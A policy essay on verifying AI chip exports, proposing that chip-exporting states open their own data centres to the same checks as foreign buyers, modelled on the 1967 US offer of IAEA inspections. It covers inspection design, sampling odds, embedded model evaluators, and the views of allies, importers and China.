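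Nvidia replied within days with a blog post headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hidden controls would give hackers something to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* made a similar case against the original bill and extended the argument to allied countries that depend on American chips. Huizenga's later text partly addresses this objection by directing the department to prioritize reducing security risks when it considers stronger mechanisms.

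How much a check reveals depends on its design. A timed reply reveals little beyond the chip's identity and rough location. Nvidia's software collects far more, including how hard each processor is working and how much data moves between processors, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. These figures go to a service that Nvidia runs, and a competitor could learn something from them about how a company trains its models. West Germany had a similar worry about IAEA inspectors in 1967. Customers can at least inspect the code of Nvidia's software, and the software cannot disable a chip.

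### Objections about sovereignty

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. China is the target of the rule, so its reaction does not show what other buyers think.

Countries that buy chips legitimately have their own reasons to object. The rule lets an American agency decide which customers a Malaysian company may serve with equipment in Malaysia that it has paid for. Because the requirements could conflict with local law, Huizenga's text requires the department to explain how they would work in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad.

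Governments that want the chips may be reluctant to complain. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips if they met security and reporting conditions. Both were eager to buy, so their acceptance does not show that they thought the conditions were fair.

### Objections about unequal treatment

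Allies objected most clearly to unequal treatment of buyers. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Two European commissioners protested on the day the rule was published, saying the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

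Malaysia and Thailand were more guarded when they faced restrictions of their own. In July 2025, after news of a draft rule for the two countries, Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* quoted earlier replies from both governments. Thailand said it was waiting for details, and Malaysia's trade ministry said clear and consistent policies were essential for the technology sector.

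Neither these governments nor the commissioners argued that American data centres should accept the same checks. That argument would be the closest equivalent of the Canadian complaint in 1967 about competitors who escaped inspection. A few public statements do not show how many buyers hold this view, and governments may have raised it privately, as American allies did for months before Johnson's speech. The Asian replies also came more than a year before BIS exempted American companies from the new licences in the five countries. That exemption gives a Malaysian or Brazilian cloud company a more immediate grievance than the lack of checks on American data centres, because it favours an American competitor in the company's home market.

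## What could a comparable offer by chip-exporting states achieve?

A state that exports AI chips could make a comparable offer by opening its own civilian data centres to the checks it asks foreign buyers to accept. A body that the buyers trust would carry out the checks. The offer could help allied governments defend the checks at home and would give inspectors real data centres in which to develop their methods. It would do less for importers who mainly object to the export licence, and it would probably change little in China.

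No exporting state has announced such an offer, and no published proposal appears to be modeled on Johnson's. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and mentions voluntary offer agreements, but leaves those agreements outside the study's scope. The comparison with 1967 that follows is therefore new.

### Published plans for inspecting AI computing

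Most published plans start from a treaty that would bind every member, so no state would need to volunteer. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to a voluntary first step. It proposes an international AI agency that would eventually inspect data centres, with trial audits along the way. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters of chips, under rules that protect trade secrets. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing such secrets. He also worries that democratic allies might fall behind by accepting monitoring that other countries ignore, a concern much like Canada's in 1967.

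In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group, drafted a treaty based on reciprocity between rivals. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, using declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Members could also demand challenge inspections of sites they suspect, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

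Inspectors inside a data centre could check its total computing power and examine the records of large training runs, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adding cameras to show whether anyone has moved or tampered with the chips. It also suggests checking a building during construction for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, much as the IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants.

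Some of the verification technology is not ready, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often take its place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

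All these plans are meant to catch a government that breaks a limit on AI. An offer like Johnson's would have the easier task of showing that American companies face the same checks as foreign ones. The most useful guide for that purpose is *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which examines ten checks on exported chips that could start within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and timed location checks as highly effective, though inspections are much more intrusive. They also rate asking an owner, at short notice, to send back particular chips as highly effective. They give a low rating to tracing chips through shipping documents, partly because sellers can forge the documents.

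Avellar and Grunewald discuss these checks only for exports, but most could also work at data centres in the United States. They also suggest that checks on exported chips would let governments test methods for later international agreements. Checks at American sites could do the same, as inspections at the Portsmouth centrifuge plant did for enrichment.

### The terms of an offer

Buyers would have to trust the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS, the American export control agency, could accredit private auditors, though no such system exists yet. Auditors who answered only to BIS would have trouble convincing a foreign government that American companies were getting equal treatment.

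*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines who carries out inspections under 33 arms control treaties. States inspected each other under 95% of the treaties between two states, while 47% of the treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The figures come from a two-day research event, and they record what states chose, which may not be what worked best. But an offer to dozens of chip buyers resembles a treaty with many members. Exporters and buyers could begin by jointly approving a few auditing firms, long before they agreed on a new agency.

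Under the nuclear agreement the government decides which facilities to list, but for data centres a fixed rule could determine most of the list. It might include every civilian site above a set amount of computing power, such as the 12 million TPP that BIS uses as its limit on rentals abroad. The government would then have to justify each site it left out.

Inspectors should choose from the list of eligible facilities, as the IAEA does, and a random draw would stop governments and competitors from influencing which ones they pick. The nuclear agreement left the IAEA free to select almost no facilities. Requiring a minimum number of inspections each year would prevent this in a chip agreement.

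Any exporting state would insist on excluding military work. Using Johnson's phrase, "direct national security significance", to define the exclusion would be risky, because a cloud company may rent computers to hospitals and the armed forces on the same site. If the government excluded whole sites, many of the largest might disappear from the list. It could instead exclude particular halls, as the United States did with the military work at the Westinghouse fuel plant. It could also publish the share of listed computing power it had excluded, which would reveal little about any one site.

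Identical procedures were the strongest part of the nuclear agreement, and an exporter could copy them easily. American and foreign data centres would answer the same timed location requests, fill in the same forms and get the same notice of visits. Krawec suggests a confidential inventory of all the hardware at a site, from chips to cooling systems, modelled on the lists that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. She rates it as hard to introduce at present because no central body has the power to demand it, but the exporting government could require it as part of a voluntary offer. Identical procedures could also improve the checks, since American companies would soon complain to Congress about any that leaked secrets or disrupted their work.

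Cost was a main reason the IAEA inspected so few American nuclear plants. An exporting state could avoid the same outcome by paying for the inspections on its own territory, as the United States did for its surplus weapons material after 1994. The money should go through a common fund, so that no company hires its own inspector. Congress might prefer to spend it on enforcement abroad. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave the agency underfunded.

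States would also need a way to withdraw sites from the offer, because a civilian data centre may later take on secret work. The offer would be more convincing if it allowed withdrawal only for national security reasons, as Britain's nuclear offer does, rather than following the looser American rule. It would also be more convincing if inspectors could make a final count of the chips before losing access.

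### An invented example: five data centres out of 200

Suppose the United States lists 200 civilian data centres and inspectors draw five of them at random each year. The chance that they visit any particular site in a given year is:

5 ÷ 200 = 2.5%

If each year's draw is independent, the chance of at least one visit in five years is:

1 − 0.975⁵ = 11.9%

The share of American sites inspected each year would be more than seven times the share of listed American nuclear facilities under inspection in 2020. Whether the burden is equal depends on how often foreign sites are inspected. If inspectors visited every foreign buyer's site once a year, a foreign site would be 40 times as likely as an American one to be inspected in a given year. Inspectors could equalise the odds by choosing American and foreign sites at random from a single pool.

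Inspectors would detect very little with a draw of this size. If one site is hiding something, they have a 2.5% chance of visiting it in a given year. If ten sites are hiding something, the chance of visiting at least one of them is about 23%. Inspectors would have to visit 100 sites a year to have an even chance of reaching the site if only one is hiding something.

| Sites drawn each year | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance of at least one visit in five years |
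|---|---|---|
| 5 of 200 | 2.5% | 12% |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 41% |
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 97% |
| 5 of 20 that compete abroad | 25% | 76% |

The last row applies the compromise that Australia proposed in the early 1970s. Inspectors would concentrate on the 20 sites that compete most directly with foreign companies, for instance by renting computers to customers overseas. They would still make only five visits a year, but within five years they would have visited most of the companies that foreign competitors care about.

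Sampling works much better inside a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. Suppose a site declares 50,000 chips and 500 of them, or 1%, are missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

Inspections assume that the chips inspectors find are real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to test that the machines work and confirm who is showing them round.

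### Where the comparison with 1967 is weak

Johnson wanted other governments to sign the NPT, and the IAEA already existed to carry out inspections. AI has no equivalent of either. The United States can also impose its chip rules without any other country's signature, so it has less reason to offer something in return.

An offer by exporting states would still need importers' cooperation to check chips abroad. An importing country could admit inspectors and share its customs records in return for equal checks, or for the looser export rules that Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act allows. Governments could make such bargains one at a time, without waiting for a treaty.

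Private companies own most American data centres. They also owned many of the nuclear plants in Johnson's offer, but those plants needed federal licences, so the government could easily make their owners cooperate. Data centres need no comparable licence, so the government would have to require inspections by law, write them into contracts or rely on volunteers. A cloud company with many foreign customers might volunteer if those customers valued the inspections, but a company that served only Americans would have little reason to.

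Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate items with serial numbers, like fuel assemblies at a reactor. But inspectors cannot easily tell what a chip has been used for. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that "computations do not leave physical traces". The same article notes that nuclear inspectors can set the frequency of their visits by how long a country would need to make material for a bomb. Nobody can yet make a reliable estimate like this for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

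These problems are serious for a treaty that limits what countries may do with AI, but they matter less for a reciprocal offer, because the United States mainly asks buyers where their chips are and who is renting them. Inspectors can check a serial number or a customer's ownership records in Virginia without knowing what the customer's model does. If the United States began to demand detailed evidence of how buyers used their chips, a matching offer would be much harder to carry out.

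Civilian and military work are also harder to separate in data centres than in nuclear facilities. A reactor fuel plant and a warhead factory are usually different buildings, but a single cluster of chips can train a medical model and then a cyberweapon. Foreign governments have the same difficulty with their own data centres, so they would probably demand any exclusion that the United States claimed. That might discourage the United States from claiming too many exclusions, or it might leave both sides with very little to inspect.

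Inspectors would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put salaries at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would have to compete for those engineers if it judged the dangers of new models, but could employ mostly auditors and technicians if it counted chips and checked customer records.

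### Outside checks that American companies have accepted

American AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders examine their models, though not their chips. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to stronger assessment by independent evaluators embedded in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto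 METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far.

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets outsiders such as METR see the evidence and publish their conclusions. IAEA inspectors work on similar terms. The METR arrangement suggests that a secretive AI company can accept such terms, at least with an evaluator it knows.

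OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in its development. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI gives each assessor access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

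Anthropic and OpenAI chose all of these evaluators themselves, and experts told Reuters that this raised doubts about the evaluators' independence. A foreign government would have the same doubts about chip inspectors chosen by American companies, so a reciprocal offer could not copy this arrangement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but commits them to less. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Six companies, including Nvidia, signed the one-page accord on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works. An external auditor and a committee of the board will review the results. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Baker Botts' *Recent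 Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The audits cover model safety, so they will not show foreign buyers where American chips are or who rents them. Still, companies used to outside auditors might find a later chip inspection less alarming.

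### Allies

Allied governments are the audience most like that of 1967. Companies in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply the chip industry and also buy finished American chips. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, a Japanese cloud company may have to account for its chips while its American competitors do not. Japan could then make the same complaint it made about reactor fuel.

Exporters could address that complaint with a reciprocal offer before it became a serious dispute. The offer would be stronger if several exporters made it together, as the United States and Britain did in 1967, because no country's companies would be alone in accepting inspection at home. Allied ministers could point to the offer when they defended location checks to their parliaments.

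Allies have hardly asked for such an offer, which weakens the case for it. In 1967, by contrast, Canada and West Germany had both indicated that inspections of American facilities would help win them over. Inspections of American data centres would not address the European complaint about chip quotas. An offer made now would probably earn some goodwill but few concrete concessions. It could achieve more if Washington linked it to a specific request, such as permission for regular inspections of data centres in allied countries.

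### Other importers

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have a more immediate complaint, which is that their companies need a new licence and their American competitors do not. Inspecting data centres in the United States would not get those companies their licences any sooner.

For these countries, a useful offer would start with the American-owned data centres on their territory. The United States could let the same auditors visit American and local companies there, at the same rate and under the same rules. Much of the information is already in the companies' monthly reports to BIS. Local companies could also judge whether they were being treated equally, which they could hardly do from reports about sites in the United States.

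Even then, the licence would remain the larger burden. The United States could remove the difference between American and foreign companies by requiring licences of its own companies or by exempting foreign companies that pass inspections. An exemption would give importers a strong reason to accept inspectors, and American companies would object to it less. It would also be a stronger signal of good faith than inspections alone, because American companies would lose an advantage.

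### China

China's position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1967 than to Japan's or West Germany's. Its main difficulty is that the United States refuses to sell it the best chips, and equal inspections would not change what the United States is willing to sell. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

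An offer might do slightly more to ease China's fear of hidden controls in American chips. If data centres in the United States used the same location feature, any flaw in it would expose American companies too. But Chinese officials would have to believe that the chips sold to China had the same design as those used in the United States. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how rivals might come to trust a security design, for example by examining an existing one or developing a new one together. Either would require technical cooperation well beyond a voluntary offer.

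Rivals have also found it hard to agree on even a few inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides never closed that gap, though they had other differences as well.

The United States and China announced a formal dialogue on AI during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither quoted passage mentions inspections. Earlier talks, which began in Geneva in 2024, had modest results, the most important being an agreement that November to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, according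 to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Afterwards he said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

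VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In the same article, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Both countries could accept this reporting duty on equal terms without admitting inspectors. If Washington later offered to open its data centres to a body that China trusted, it would almost certainly want China to open its own in return, and the two governments would then be negotiating a treaty.
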